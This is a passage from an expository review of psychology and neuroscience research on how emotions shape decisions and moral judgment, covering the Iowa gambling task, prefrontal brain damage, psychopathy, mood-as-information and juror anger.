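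In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio, Tranel and colleagues (1997) then compared these responses with what people knew. They tested ten healthy participants and six patients. They stopped the game after card 20, and then after every ten cards, and asked participants for all they knew about the game and how they felt about it.

After about ten cards, the healthy participants started to sweat before choosing from the bad decks, when they still said they had no idea what was going on. By about card 50, all of them had a hunch that decks A and B were riskier. By about card 80, seven of the ten could explain why. The other three never could, but they still played normally. The patients never developed the anticipatory response. Three of the six eventually worked out which decks were bad and why, but they went on choosing badly.

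Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious biases guide behaviour before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge may not be enough without those biases. The three patients who understood the game are good evidence that a person can know the right choice and still not make it, but this doesn't show that they failed because they lacked a bodily signal.

### How much did the players know?

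Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the open-ended questions had missed much of what participants knew. People often keep tentative ideas to themselves, or don't think of them when asked for everything they know. In the original study, participants had also picked only slightly more good cards than bad ones before they reported a hunch, and the difference was not statistically significant.

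Maia and McClelland had 20 students play the game and answer much more specific questions at the same intervals. The students rated each deck and estimated its average result, how much it paid, and how often and how heavily it lost. They also named the deck they would choose if they had to stick with one for the rest of the game. Another 20 students answered only the original questions. The two groups played about equally well. With the original questions, the study also reproduced the statistically significant findings from 1997, so these students were probably not unusually perceptive.

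The researchers judged each choice by the results the student had seen so far, because decks A and B are ahead early in the game. Each time they asked, most students could identify a deck that had been doing well, and students identified such decks more reliably than they chose them. Almost everyone who chose well could give figures that justified the choice. One student's figures didn't justify hers, but her explanations of her ratings showed that she had noticed enough to choose as she did.

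People don't always act on what they know, and Maia and McClelland don't claim to have ruled out unconscious influences. The students may have worked out their estimates only when asked for them. A student who calls a deck bad may also be reporting how she feels about it. Dunn and colleagues point out that a conscious sense that a deck is bad would fit the broader idea that emotion guides decisions, but it would not fit the claim that the emotion works before people are aware of it.

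The Iowa group replied in 2005 that the sweating starts before the knowledge that Maia and McClelland found. Dunn and colleagues doubt this, because students already understood something about the decks by card 20. Neither experiment can show which came first, because the sweating began at around card 10 and nobody asked the participants anything until card 20.

The Iowa group also wrote that the main claim of the hypothesis was that emotional signals assist thinking, even when people are not conscious of them. They said unconscious signals had never been its core. Dunn and colleagues see this as a retreat that makes the hypothesis hard to distinguish from other accounts of decision-making.

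If people know which decks are bad as soon as they feel uneasy about them, the unease adds little to what they could already say. But the card game may be poorly suited to detecting feelings that people can't yet explain. Maia and McClelland note that players can take as long as they like, the results appear as numbers, and each deck behaves fairly consistently. The buyer has to interpret a hurried answer while the conversation moves on. Her feeling could still reflect something she can't put into words, even if the card players' feelings don't.

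### What does sweating measure?

Sweating is also weaker evidence about a person's feelings than the original researchers assumed, because it shows arousal but not whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. In the standard game, the bad decks have the biggest wins as well as the biggest losses, so people might sweat before choosing from them simply because more money is at stake.

Tomb and colleagues, whose experiment Maia and McClelland discuss, changed the decks so that the good ones had the biggest wins and losses. Participants still preferred the good decks, but now they sweated more before choosing from them. Damasio and his colleagues replied that a marker can be positive as well as negative. That is possible, but if a person sweats as much before a large gain as before a large loss, the sweating doesn't indicate which is coming, so some other bodily signal has to.

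Some people also learn the game without any distinctive bodily response. Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Crone and colleagues divided 96 students into three groups by how well they played a modified version. Only the best players sweated more before choosing from bad decks. The middle group also learned to prefer the good decks, but their sweating and heart rate did not differ between good and bad decks.

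### Why do the patients keep losing?

The Iowa group called the patients' problem "myopia for the future", meaning that the patients chased an immediate $100 and ignored later losses. Maia and McClelland object that any penalty comes with the same card as the reward. A card from deck A or B loses $25 on average, while one from C or D gains $25, so someone who cared only about the next card would still do best to avoid A and B.

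They prefer an explanation based on the order of the cards. Deck B pays $100 nine times in a row before its first penalty. Under the update rule, with a learning rate of 0.2 and a starting value of 0, those nine wins would raise the deck's value to about $87. The next card pays $100 and costs $1,250, which would lower the value to about −$161. To play well, a person has to learn to avoid a deck that she first learned to like.

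The neuroscientists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested whether patients have trouble with this kind of reversal. Patients whose damage was confined to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex learned which of two choices paid off as well as healthy people did, but had difficulty changing their behaviour when the researchers switched the pay-offs. Fellows and Farah then rearranged the cards in the gambling task so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, and the patients played about as well as everyone else. Patients who had more trouble with reversals also tended to have more trouble in daily life.

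In an earlier experiment by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes could say that the pay-offs had changed, but they went on responding as before. They resemble the three patients who could explain the card game but kept losing. But the difficulty can't extend to every change of rule, because Elliot coped well when the examiner changed the rule in the card-sorting test.

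If these patients lack somatic markers, as the Iowa group holds, their success with the rearranged decks suggests that people can learn to avoid bad options without these markers. Patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in working memory, also do badly at the task, so poor play is not a specific sign of missing emotion. But the reversal findings are compatible with the broader idea that learned values guide choice. A person who keeps choosing something that has turned out badly may have failed to revise its value, or may have revised it without this affecting her choices.

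### How well do bodily responses predict choices?

In their 2019 review, Simonovic and colleagues pooled experiments that measured healthy people's skin conductance during the game. Across 15 studies with 1,147 participants, people with stronger anticipatory responses tended to play better. Most of these studies measured how much more a person responded before choosing from bad decks than from good ones. The correlation was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in performance.

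The evidence that people respond more strongly before bad decks was weaker. Eight studies with 678 participants gave an average effect of 0.10, and the review found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. The two largest effects, 0.73 and 0.77, came from experiments with only 12 people each. The largest experiment, with 445 people, found an effect of 0.09.

The correlation with performance also doesn't show which causes which. A bodily response might steer people away from bad decks, or people who have worked out that a deck is bad might get nervous when they reach for it. In an experiment by Fernie and Tunney that the review includes, participants knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards but never developed a distinctive skin response.

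More recent measurements are also mixed. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023) describes two experiments that measured skin conductance after wins and losses. In the first, people responded more strongly to losses, as the hypothesis predicts, but the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far into the game people were. In the second, people responded more strongly to gains.

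There is better evidence that feelings help people make decisions than that feelings guide choices before people know why. Elliot and patients like him lost much of their emotional life along with their ability to run their affairs, and bodily responses are modestly associated with better play in the gambling task. Neither finding proves that feelings cause better decisions. But nobody has convincingly shown that healthy people choose well in the task before they have any conscious idea of which decks are good.

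### From money to morality

The gambling task is also about money. When a penalty comes up, the player immediately sees exactly how much play money she has lost. A person who betrays a friend rarely gets such clear feedback, and will feel bad only if the friend's suffering matters to him. Someone whose feelings guide him well in the gambling task could therefore still have feelings that guide him poorly in how he treats people.

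Damasio and his student Paul Eslinger also gave Elliot a series of ethical dilemmas, such as whether he would steal if he needed cash and was almost certain not to get caught. He answered by the same principles as the people in the laboratory. A person with very little feeling can apparently still make ordinary moral judgments, at least on familiar questions.

Feelings may still have played a part in those verdicts. Elliot fell ill as an adult, so he may have relied on principles he learned while his emotions were intact. The questions were also simple, and patients with similar damage judge some harder dilemmas differently from other people.

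## What happens to moral judgment when emotion is impaired?

Elliot lost most of his feelings but still gave ordinary answers to simple ethical questions. But moral judgment involves more than answering such questions. Suppose a buyer stopped feeling anything about how people treat one another. She might lose the verdict that fraud is wrong. She might lose sensitivity to new cases, still condemning fraud but failing to recognise an unfamiliar kind. Or she might lose motivation, recognising the fraud but taking part anyway because it no longer bothered her.

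Researchers have looked for these losses in people who have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, psychopathy, or trouble identifying their own feelings. None of these people lack emotion altogether, so they only approximate someone who makes moral judgments without feelings.

### The switch and the footbridge

Most of the experiments use variants of two dilemmas. In the footbridge case, pushing a man into the path of a runaway trolley would save five people. In the switch case, a bystander can save the five by diverting the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Psychologists call the choice to sacrifice one person utilitarian, because it saves the most lives, and the refusal deontological, because it respects a duty not to kill.

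Far more people would flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one than would push a man off a footbridge to stop it. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave 672 Dutch adults a set of such dilemmas online. On average, 75% accepted the sacrifice when the harm was impersonal, as in the switch case, and 37% when it was personal, as in the footbridge case.

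If Greene is right that people refuse to push because of an emotional reaction that the switch case does not trigger, people with weaker emotions should be more willing to push but should answer the switch case like anyone else. If emotions merely follow judgments already made, weaker emotions should not change either answer.

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. They studied six people whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex had been damaged on both sides in adulthood. The patients' intelligence was largely intact, but they had abnormal skin responses to disturbing pictures, and their families described a marked loss of empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The researchers compared them with 12 people who had brain damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. Everyone said whether they would perform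 the action in each of 50 scenarios, of which 32 raised a moral question and 18 did not. The patients answered the 18 non-moral scenarios normally.

| Moral scenarios | Number | Example | The patients' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | 11 | Diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one | Similar to other people's |
| Personal, low conflict | 8 | Abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | All refused, like almost everyone else |
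| Personal, high conflict | 13 | Smothering a baby to save a group of people | More willing to act than either comparison group |

In the high-conflict scenarios, the patients' odds of saying yes were about five times those of the other groups. For instance, if half of healthy people said yes to smothering the baby, odds five times as high would mean that about 83% of the patients did. The patients were more likely to say yes in all 13 scenarios.

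Healthy people rated the low-conflict scenarios as no less emotional than the high-conflict ones, yet the patients still rejected every action in them. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules, such as not harming people and saving as many as possible. Only the rule against harm weighs heavily when someone wants to abandon a baby for convenience. When the rules conflict, a healthy person's horror at the act usually helps them decide, and the patients felt less of that horror.

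Cima and colleagues doubt that emotion decides what is right, even in these cases. It might instead adjust how bad an act seems, so that the patients still think smothering the baby is bad, but less bad than other people do. In a close dilemma, though, that difference can be enough to change the judgment.

Six patients is a small sample, and the difference from the healthy group was only just statistically significant, but later research supports the finding. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a 2018 review, reports that such patients choose the utilitarian option more often, decide faster and sweat less than other people while considering these dilemmas. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports the reverse in patients with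 damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. These patients showed more arousal than healthy people and approved of fewer sacrifices.

The patients in these experiments still had some emotions. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. People with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers unusually often, apparently because they get angry. The damage seems to impair mainly feelings that concern other people, such as compassion and guilt.

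### When an attempted murder fails

Trolley dilemmas are strange, and people disagree about the right answers. Failed attempts to hurt someone are a more ordinary test of moral judgment. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) used such cases in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*. They gave 24 short stories to nine patients with ventromedial damage, seven people with damage elsewhere in the brain and eight healthy people.

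Each story had four versions. In one story, a woman puts a white powder in her friend's coffee. She believes it is either sugar or poison, and it is in fact either sugar or poison, so the act is harmless, an accident, a failed poisoning or a successful one. Participants rated the act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible).

The patients differed from the other groups only on failed attempts, which they judged far more leniently. All nine rated failed attempts as more permissible than accidents. They still recognized intentions, because they rated a failed attempt as worse than a harmless act and an accident as better than a deliberate killing. Young and colleagues propose that these patients still respond emotionally to harm that has happened, but not to harm that they have to infer or imagine, such as the harm a would-be poisoner intended.

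This is hard to reconcile with the idea that explicit rules compensate for missing feelings. Everyone knows the rule against attempted murder, and these patients generally know the moral rules of their society, but they apparently failed to give that knowledge its usual weight. The practical consequences could be considerable, since a failed attempt is as much evidence of a person's intentions as a successful one. A buyer who dismisses a seller's failed fraud because she lost no money ignores an excellent reason not to deal with him again.

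It is less certain that missing emotion explains the result, since the researchers did not measure the patients' feelings during the task. The 2018 review suggests that patients may have a broader difficulty considering anything beyond what is immediately present, including other people's intentions. It also reports abnormal judgments of accidents, although the nine patients judged accidents normally.

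### Damage in childhood

All these patients had grown up with intact brains, but Damasio's laboratory also studied two young adults who suffered frontal damage as babies. A vehicle ran over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons removed a tumour from the other when he was three months old. Both did well on standard tests of intelligence and memory and grew up in stable homes with siblings who turned out well.

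By the age of three, the girl hardly responded to punishment. As they grew older, both stole, lied and became violent, and neither showed guilt. People who suffer similar damage as adults rarely behave this badly, and tend to harm mainly themselves, as Elliot did. They can usually explain social and moral rules when asked, but the two young adults reasoned about moral dilemmas largely in terms of avoiding punishment, as a ten-year-old might.

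Bradley Taber-Thomas and his colleagues then studied eight people who had suffered ventromedial damage by the age of 16. They compared these eight with nine people who had early damage elsewhere, and with the six patients and 12 healthy people from the experiment by Koenigs and colleagues (Ulu, 2014, *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer*).

The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014) reports that people with early damage to this region were much more willing to break moral rules for their own benefit, for example by lying on a résumé or harming an annoying boss. Patients whose damage occurred in adulthood were rarely willing to do so. Those injured before age five were the most willing. But the early group answered normally when asked whether to lie to save others from physical harm.

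The researchers think this part of the brain helps children learn from experience that selfish acts are bad. When a child grabs a toy, the other child protests and a parent may step in. If an injury keeps these reactions from mattering to her, and she expected nothing, the update rule produces no prediction error, so she learns nothing from them. Someone injured at 40 learned the lesson decades earlier and can still use it.

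For basic rules against selfish harm, the evidence suggests that emotion matters more for acquiring moral knowledge than for using it, but this conclusion is tentative. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (2011) points out that early damage may disrupt the development of other brain areas that depend on the damaged one, so people with early damage may have lost more than emotional learning. They also seem to have learned that other people's welfare matters, since they would lie to protect it, so they may know that harming the boss is wrong but care more about themselves. Adults with later damage misjudge failed attempts despite decades of normal learning, which suggests that emotion matters for using moral knowledge too.

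The samples are also tiny. The comparison includes two people with damage in infancy, eight with damage by age 16 and six with damage in adulthood. The apparent effect of age comes from dividing those eight into smaller groups. Researchers in Iowa recruited all of these patients, and five of the nine who judged failed attempts had already taken part in the 2007 experiment, so the studies are not independent.

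### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy and guilt. It is far more common than early brain damage, so researchers can study larger groups. However, psychopaths' brains usually look normal on a standard scan.

Young children can tell moral transgressions from breaches of social rules, but in 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopaths had trouble doing so. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, he studied patients in psychiatric hospitals whom the law classed as having psychopathic disorder. Cima and colleagues give the example of one man who wears pyjamas to a restaurant and another who hits a waiter there for no reason. An adult psychopath will typically call both acts equally forbidden. Blair attributed the problem to a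 lack of empathy, since a person who is unmoved by the waiter's pain may see hitting him as just another broken rule.

Oddly, people who supposedly lack moral understanding condemned too much, perhaps because some of them were trying to make a good impression. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012), Aharoni and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling 109 imprisoned offenders that exactly half of the listed acts were moral transgressions and asking them to pick out which. Offenders with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than the others.

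*Psychopaths and blame* argues that this version of the task was too easy. Knowing how many of the acts are moral transgressions gives people a clue, and intelligent offenders can sort the acts by recalling how other people talk about them. Intelligence did explain about half of the variation in performance. Offenders who scored higher on the emotional part of the psychopathy assessment, which covers traits such as shallow feeling and lack of remorse, also did worse. Blair may therefore have been right that missing emotion makes the two kinds of wrong harder to tell apart, but many psychopaths can evidently do it, at least with some help.

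Cima and colleagues state a bolder conclusion in their title, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. In a separate stress test, the stress hormone cortisol did not rise significantly in the psychopaths, as it did in the other two groups. Yet the psychopaths answered the dilemmas much as the other men did, and they too accepted more impersonal harms than personal ones.

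With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Their average approval was higher than the other groups' in eight of the 11 dilemmas in which a personal harm would benefit others, though their answers varied too much for this to be reliable. The experiment also didn't measure whether the men cared about right and wrong. The researchers inferred from the men's crimes and emotional profile that they didn't.

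A much larger body of evidence suggests a small difference. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated with atypical moral judgment at 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. The correlation was 0.16 for sacrificial dilemmas and a statistically non-significant 0.10 for tests of moral reasoning. It was 0.18 in published studies but only 0.03 in unpublished ones, so even 0.14 may be too high. The analysis did not include Blair's task, and many of the participants were students or members of the public who filled in a personality questionnaire.

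Counting utilitarian answers as atypical also obscures why people give them. A person may push the man because she cares a lot about the five or because she cares very little about him. Researchers can separate these motives with the CNI model, which uses answers to several versions of each dilemma to estimate how sensitive a person is to consequences and to moral norms, and how strongly she prefers doing nothing in general. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reviews this research and finds that people with more psychopathic traits are consistently less sensitive to moral norms. In one experiment, some participants said what they personally found acceptable and others said what they thought society would accept. The results suggested that people with psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

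Psychopaths may also be insensitive to particular kinds of harm. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies in which psychopathy affected judgments about frightening people but made little difference to judgments about injuring them. This fits other evidence that psychopaths respond weakly to other people's fear. Someone who barely registers that fear can still see an injury and apply the many explicit rules against causing one, but has less evidence that a threat has gone too far. Most trolley dilemmas are about death, so they would not reveal this insensitivity.

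### Feelings that people cannot identify

People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their feelings. They are an interesting comparison because they may still have the feelings. A buyer with alexithymia might feel her stomach tighten when a seller dodges a question and mistake the feeling for hunger.

*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (2014) links the trait to greater acceptance of sacrifices in moral dilemmas, and attributes this to weaker concern for the victim. Patients with ventromedial damage show a similar pattern. But if this explanation is right, people with the trait judge differently because they feel less for others, not because they can't name what they feel. The finding therefore doesn't show whether a person has to recognise an emotion to benefit from it.

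### Knowing without being moved

Much of this research asks people what they would do, and the answer may reflect their motivation as much as their moral opinion. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) describes an experiment in which 102 students said, for each dilemma, whether a sacrifice was acceptable and whether they would make it. Students with stronger psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, were more willing to make the sacrifice but no more likely to call it acceptable.

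Koenigs and colleagues asked only what people would do, so their patients may also have been more willing to smother the baby without thinking it more acceptable. But ventromedial damage must affect more than patients' willingness to act, because the patients who excused failed attempts to harm someone were rating other people's conduct.

*Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024) provides more direct evidence that such damage reduces motivation. In the study, 25 patients with such damage, 15 people with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people chose between resting and making a physical effort to earn a reward. Sometimes the reward went to them and sometimes to another person. The patients exerted less force than either comparison group when somebody else would benefit. Damage towards the middle of the region made people less helpful, while damage towards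 the side made them more helpful.

A loss of motivation can also lead to a loss of information. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy* that patients who seem to lack empathy may be unable to read other people's emotions accurately, or may not be inclined to try. Someone who is able to recognize a colleague's fear will still miss it if they never bother to look.

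## How do people use feelings as evidence, and when do they misread them?

Even people whose emotions are intact often can't tell what caused a feeling. A buyer's tight stomach, for example, might come from a shifty seller or a stuffy room. The best-known account of how people use such feelings is the affect-as-information theory, which the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore (2007) set out in *Feelings and Phenomenal Experiences*. When people judge something, they often ask themselves, usually without noticing, "How do I feel about it?" They treat the answer as evidence about the thing itself, unless they trace the feeling to another cause.

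### Trusting the feeling by default

According to Schwarz and Clore, people assume by default that their feelings are about whatever they are thinking about. Someone who feels uneasy while dealing with a seller, for example, will attribute the unease to the seller unless they have a reason not to. People rely on feelings most when judging whether they like something, or when a question is so complicated that consulting a feeling is much easier than reviewing the facts.

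Moods are easier to misread than emotions such as anger because they aren't about anything in particular, which makes their cause harder to identify. Anger can still affect unrelated judgments once it fades, because a person may stay irritable after they stop thinking about what provoked them.

Clore's earlier work suggested that people come to like anyone who is around when they feel good. He came to the theory by wondering why, in that case, they don't all fall in love with the paymaster. According to the theory, they don't because they know their good feeling comes from the money.

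Knowing the cause of a feeling can restore its value as evidence. When a bad smell sometimes made the buyer uneasy, her unease raised the probability of betrayal only to about 15%. If she notices when the room smells, she can disregard her unease at those meetings, where the probability stays at 10%. At the other meetings, her unease raises it to 31%, as before. But if she blames the smell for unease that the seller caused, she ignores good evidence.

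### The weather and life satisfaction

Schwarz and Clore first tested the theory in two experiments, reported in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983) and revisited in *Mood as Information* (2003). In the first, 61 students sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room, described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail, and then rated how satisfied they were with life in general. The experimenters told some students that the room tended to make people tense and depressed, and others that it made people elated.

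Describing a sad event lowered students' satisfaction, but it had little effect on those who could blame the room for their mood. This is evidence against a rival theory that a bad mood lowers people's ratings by bringing bad memories to mind. All the students in the sad group had just described a bad memory, but it hardly affected their ratings if they discounted the feeling that came with it. They were wrong to discount it, though, because the experimenters had led them to blame the room for sadness that came from a real event in their lives.

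In the second and much more famous experiment, an interviewer pretending to call from out of town telephoned 84 people, either on the first sunny days of spring or several days into a spell of rain. On a ten-point scale, people rated their satisfaction with life at 6.57 on average on the sunny days and 4.86 on the rainy ones. When the interviewer first asked in passing how the weather was, the difference disappeared. Lumen Learning's textbook *Social Cognition and Affect* adds that people's moods still varied with the weather after this question. They apparently stopped treating their mood as evidence about their lives.

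The study compared sunny and rainy days and used three ways of opening the call, which made six groups of only about 14 people each. The effect was also implausibly large. Simonsohn (2015) points out in *Rain & Happiness* that the 1.7-point gap is bigger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed.

Much larger samples show little or no effect. *Subjective Well-Being* (Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden, 2012) matched an Australian household survey to weather records and compared each person's answers on different days. People reported higher satisfaction on sunnier days, but a typical increase in sunshine raised it by only about 0.01 points on an eleven-point scale. The estimated difference between the best and worst weather in the data was only 0.32 points. Simonsohn also cites a study of a million Americans by Richard Lucas and Nicole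 Lawless, who found no effect of weather, even on days that were unusually sunny for the season. *Can sunshine make you happier?* (Dolan, 2025) reports that a large Chinese study found slightly higher satisfaction on sunnier days.

Schwarz objected that his experiment was about how people explain their moods, and that the later surveys didn't measure mood at all. Simonsohn agrees that the theory may still be right. Weather has very little effect on mood, so it is a poor way to test how people use their moods. The Australian data even give the theory some support, because they fit the idea that people rely on feelings when a question is hard. The weather hardly affected people's answers to nine narrower questions, such as how satisfied they were with their jobs or health, and its effect on general satisfaction shrank as they became used to the survey.

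### Does disgust make moral judgments harsher?

Other psychologists asked whether people also misread incidental feelings when they judge right and wrong. Many studied disgust, because rotten food or a dirty toilet can cause it even when nobody has done anything immoral. Landy and Goodwin (2015) explain in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* that this makes disgust a cleaner test than anger, which usually involves thinking somebody has committed an offence. If a bad smell leads people to condemn a thief more harshly, the extra condemnation can't be a response to anything the thief did.

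In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt reported that they had hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an assigned word, either "take" or "often". Participants then read short descriptions of moral offences, half of which contained their word. They rated an offence as more immoral when its description included the word.

In 2008, Simone Schnall and her colleagues used more everyday methods to induce disgust. People who smelled a novelty "fart spray" judged various offences more harshly than people who didn't. Sitting at a filthy desk, remembering a disgusting experience or watching a man search a revolting toilet in the film *Trainspotting* had the same effect, but only in people who paid close attention to their bodily sensations. In a pilot study, participants who plunged an arm into a gooey substance were no harsher than anyone else. Schnall's team suggested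 that these participants discounted their disgust because its cause was so obvious.

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments of this kind, including 19 unpublished ones. They measured each effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's judgments vary.

| Experiments | Average effect of disgust on harshness |
|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 |
| 31 published | 0.17 |
| 19 unpublished | 0.03 |
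| After correction for publication bias | −0.01 |

An effect of 0.11 means that a typical disgusted participant judges more harshly than about 54% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. The correction estimates how many small studies with disappointing results are missing, in this case ten, and fills them in.

Even 0.11 may be too high, because a participant at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for putting her there, and so already disapproving when she reads about the thief. In that case a moral reaction, not disgust, would explain her harshness. Bad tastes and smells did have larger effects than other methods, but one of the largest came from an experiment in which people swallowed a bitter drink. They almost certainly noticed what was disgusting them, so this result is hard to reconcile with the explanation of the pilot study.

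The bitter drink's effect on moral judgment did not appear in a much larger replication. In the original experiment, which had 57 participants, the drink made judgments harsher by more than a standard deviation. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020) report 11 repetitions with 1,137 participants in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*. Participants drank a bitter herbal mixture, water or fruit punch, and rated the wrongness of acts such as shoplifting or cooking and eating one's dead dog. They found the bitter drink very disgusting (5.8 out of 7), but their average ratings of wrongness, on a scale from 0 to 100, were 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the punch.

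Some participants guessed what the experiment was about, which could have hidden an effect. Among those who didn't, people who had the bitter drink gave harsher judgments, averaging 72.4 compared with 67.9 for people who had water. But people who had the punch averaged 72.2, so disgust can't explain the difference.

People who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgments. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, estimated the correlation at 0.23 from data on 72,443 people. But this doesn't show that disgust causes harsher judgments. Landy and Goodwin note that conservatives tend to be both more easily disgusted and, at least in some conditions, more punitive. Causation may also run the other way, if stern people are quicker to notice other people's dirt.

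### What the weak effects leave open

The experiments suggest that unrelated feelings distort moral judgment only slightly, at least for disgust. If a foul smell could easily make a shoplifter seem wicked, people's moral feelings would depend heavily on their surroundings, which would be a good reason to treat those feelings as noise. The experiments therefore remove one argument against relying on moral feelings.

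They don't show that integral affect is accurate. A buyer's unease at a seller's accent is integral because the seller caused it, but the buyer could feel it just as often with honest sellers as with cheats.

The weak effects also pose a problem for the view that emotion drives moral judgment. Participants may have ignored their disgust because they are good at setting irrelevant feelings aside, or disgust may have little influence on moral judgment whatever its source. Landy and Goodwin conclude that the results undermine what was arguably the best evidence that feelings cause moral judgments, but they allow that other feelings, such as anger at the offender, might still do so.

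Experiments on incidental affect don't show that people use feelings only by mistake. Researchers induce irrelevant feelings so that they can change what a person feels without changing what she knows about the thing she is judging. Schwarz and Clore complain that some critics have confused this method with the theory. Psychologists similarly use optical illusions to study sight, without implying that people usually see things wrongly.

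### The angry juror

Jurors provide a better test of integral affect because the case itself arouses many of their feelings. American courts tell them to decide without sympathy or passion. Anger at a defendant may still be a reasonable response to evidence that he behaved callously, but it may also change how a juror interprets the rest of the evidence.

Suppose a juror starts out thinking a defendant is as likely to be liable as not. She hears testimony that he ignored repeated warnings, which is three times as likely if he is liable, so the probability rises to 75%. The testimony also makes her angry. Her anger is fitting, but if it reflects only what she has already taken into account, it adds no new evidence. She then reads an ambiguous email that he would have been just as likely to write if he were not liable, which should leave the probability at 75%. If her anger makes the email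 seem twice as likely to come from a liable defendant as from one who is not liable, she will end up at about 86%.

Phalen, Bettis and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like*. They had 2,041 American adults read one of three civil trials based on real cases. In these cases, a doctor had missed a fatal tear in a man's aorta, an insurer had refused to pay what a customer said it owed her, or a genetic testing company had failed to warn a woman that her unborn child was at risk of cystic fibrosis. After about 23 minutes of reading, participants gave a verdict and, if they found the defendant liable, set damages. They then rated their resentment, moral outrage and disgust towards the defendant, and how far they agreed with evidence that had nothing to do with the defendant's behaviour.

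With each additional unit of negative emotion, the odds of a liable verdict were about 3.5 times as high and damages were about 14% higher. Angrier participants were also more inclined to accept unrelated evidence that favoured the plaintiff, such as the mother's statement that she would have ended the pregnancy if she had known the test result. They were less inclined to accept unrelated evidence for the defence, and both tendencies predicted liable verdicts. The pattern held even in the malpractice case, where participants generally found the defence more persuasive.

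This fits the idea that anger distorts how people weigh evidence, but does not prove it. Participants rated their emotions after giving a verdict, so some may have become angry because they had found the defendant liable. Also, a participant who thinks the mother is honest has good reason both to believe what she says about her plans and to be angry at the company she accuses. The participant's anger and view of the unrelated evidence would then go together without either distorting the other.

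Experiments that manipulate feelings give stronger evidence of distortion. *Emotion in the Behavior and Decision Making of Jurors and Judges* (Maroney, 2016) describes one in which real judges decided whether a particular way of altering a passport broke a particular law. The accused was either a father trying to save his desperately ill child or a hired killer for a drug cartel. The answer should have been the same for both, but the judges' rulings depended on who the accused was.

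The effects also differ between emotions. When researchers make mock jurors angry, the jurors are more certain of their conclusions and consider fewer factors. Sad mock jurors are better than those in a neutral mood at spotting inconsistencies in testimony. Maroney cites a preliminary analysis that found emotion has a modest to moderate influence on mock jurors' judgments of responsibility. The influence could be weaker in a real trial, where jurors hear a lot of dull testimony and have to defend their views to one another. It could also be stronger, because seeing a badly injured person in the courtroom is more upsetting than reading a summary.

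Phalen and colleagues also tested a standard court remedy. Before the trial, some participants watched a video in which a judge asked whether they could put aside any biases and apply the law. Only 11 said they couldn't, and the video did not reliably weaken the link between anger and how the others saw the evidence. The affect-as-information theory suggests this is because the judge's question, unlike a question about the weather, gives people no other explanation for what they feel. An angry juror may well be right that the defendant caused her anger, but she can still be wrong to let it affect what she believes about the plaintiff.

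Learning where a feeling came from may not always stop people from using it as evidence. Maroney cites research in which feelings continued to influence people who knew the feelings had nothing to do with the case.

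## When should a learned moral feeling be trusted?

A juror may know why she is angry at a defendant and still be wrong to be angry, because misleading experience shaped her anger. Railton is optimistic about what people learn when experience shapes their feelings. In his 2017 reply, Greene argues that people need the right experience as well as a sophisticated capacity to learn, and he thinks they often lack that experience on the questions they argue about.

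### Good data and a good trainer

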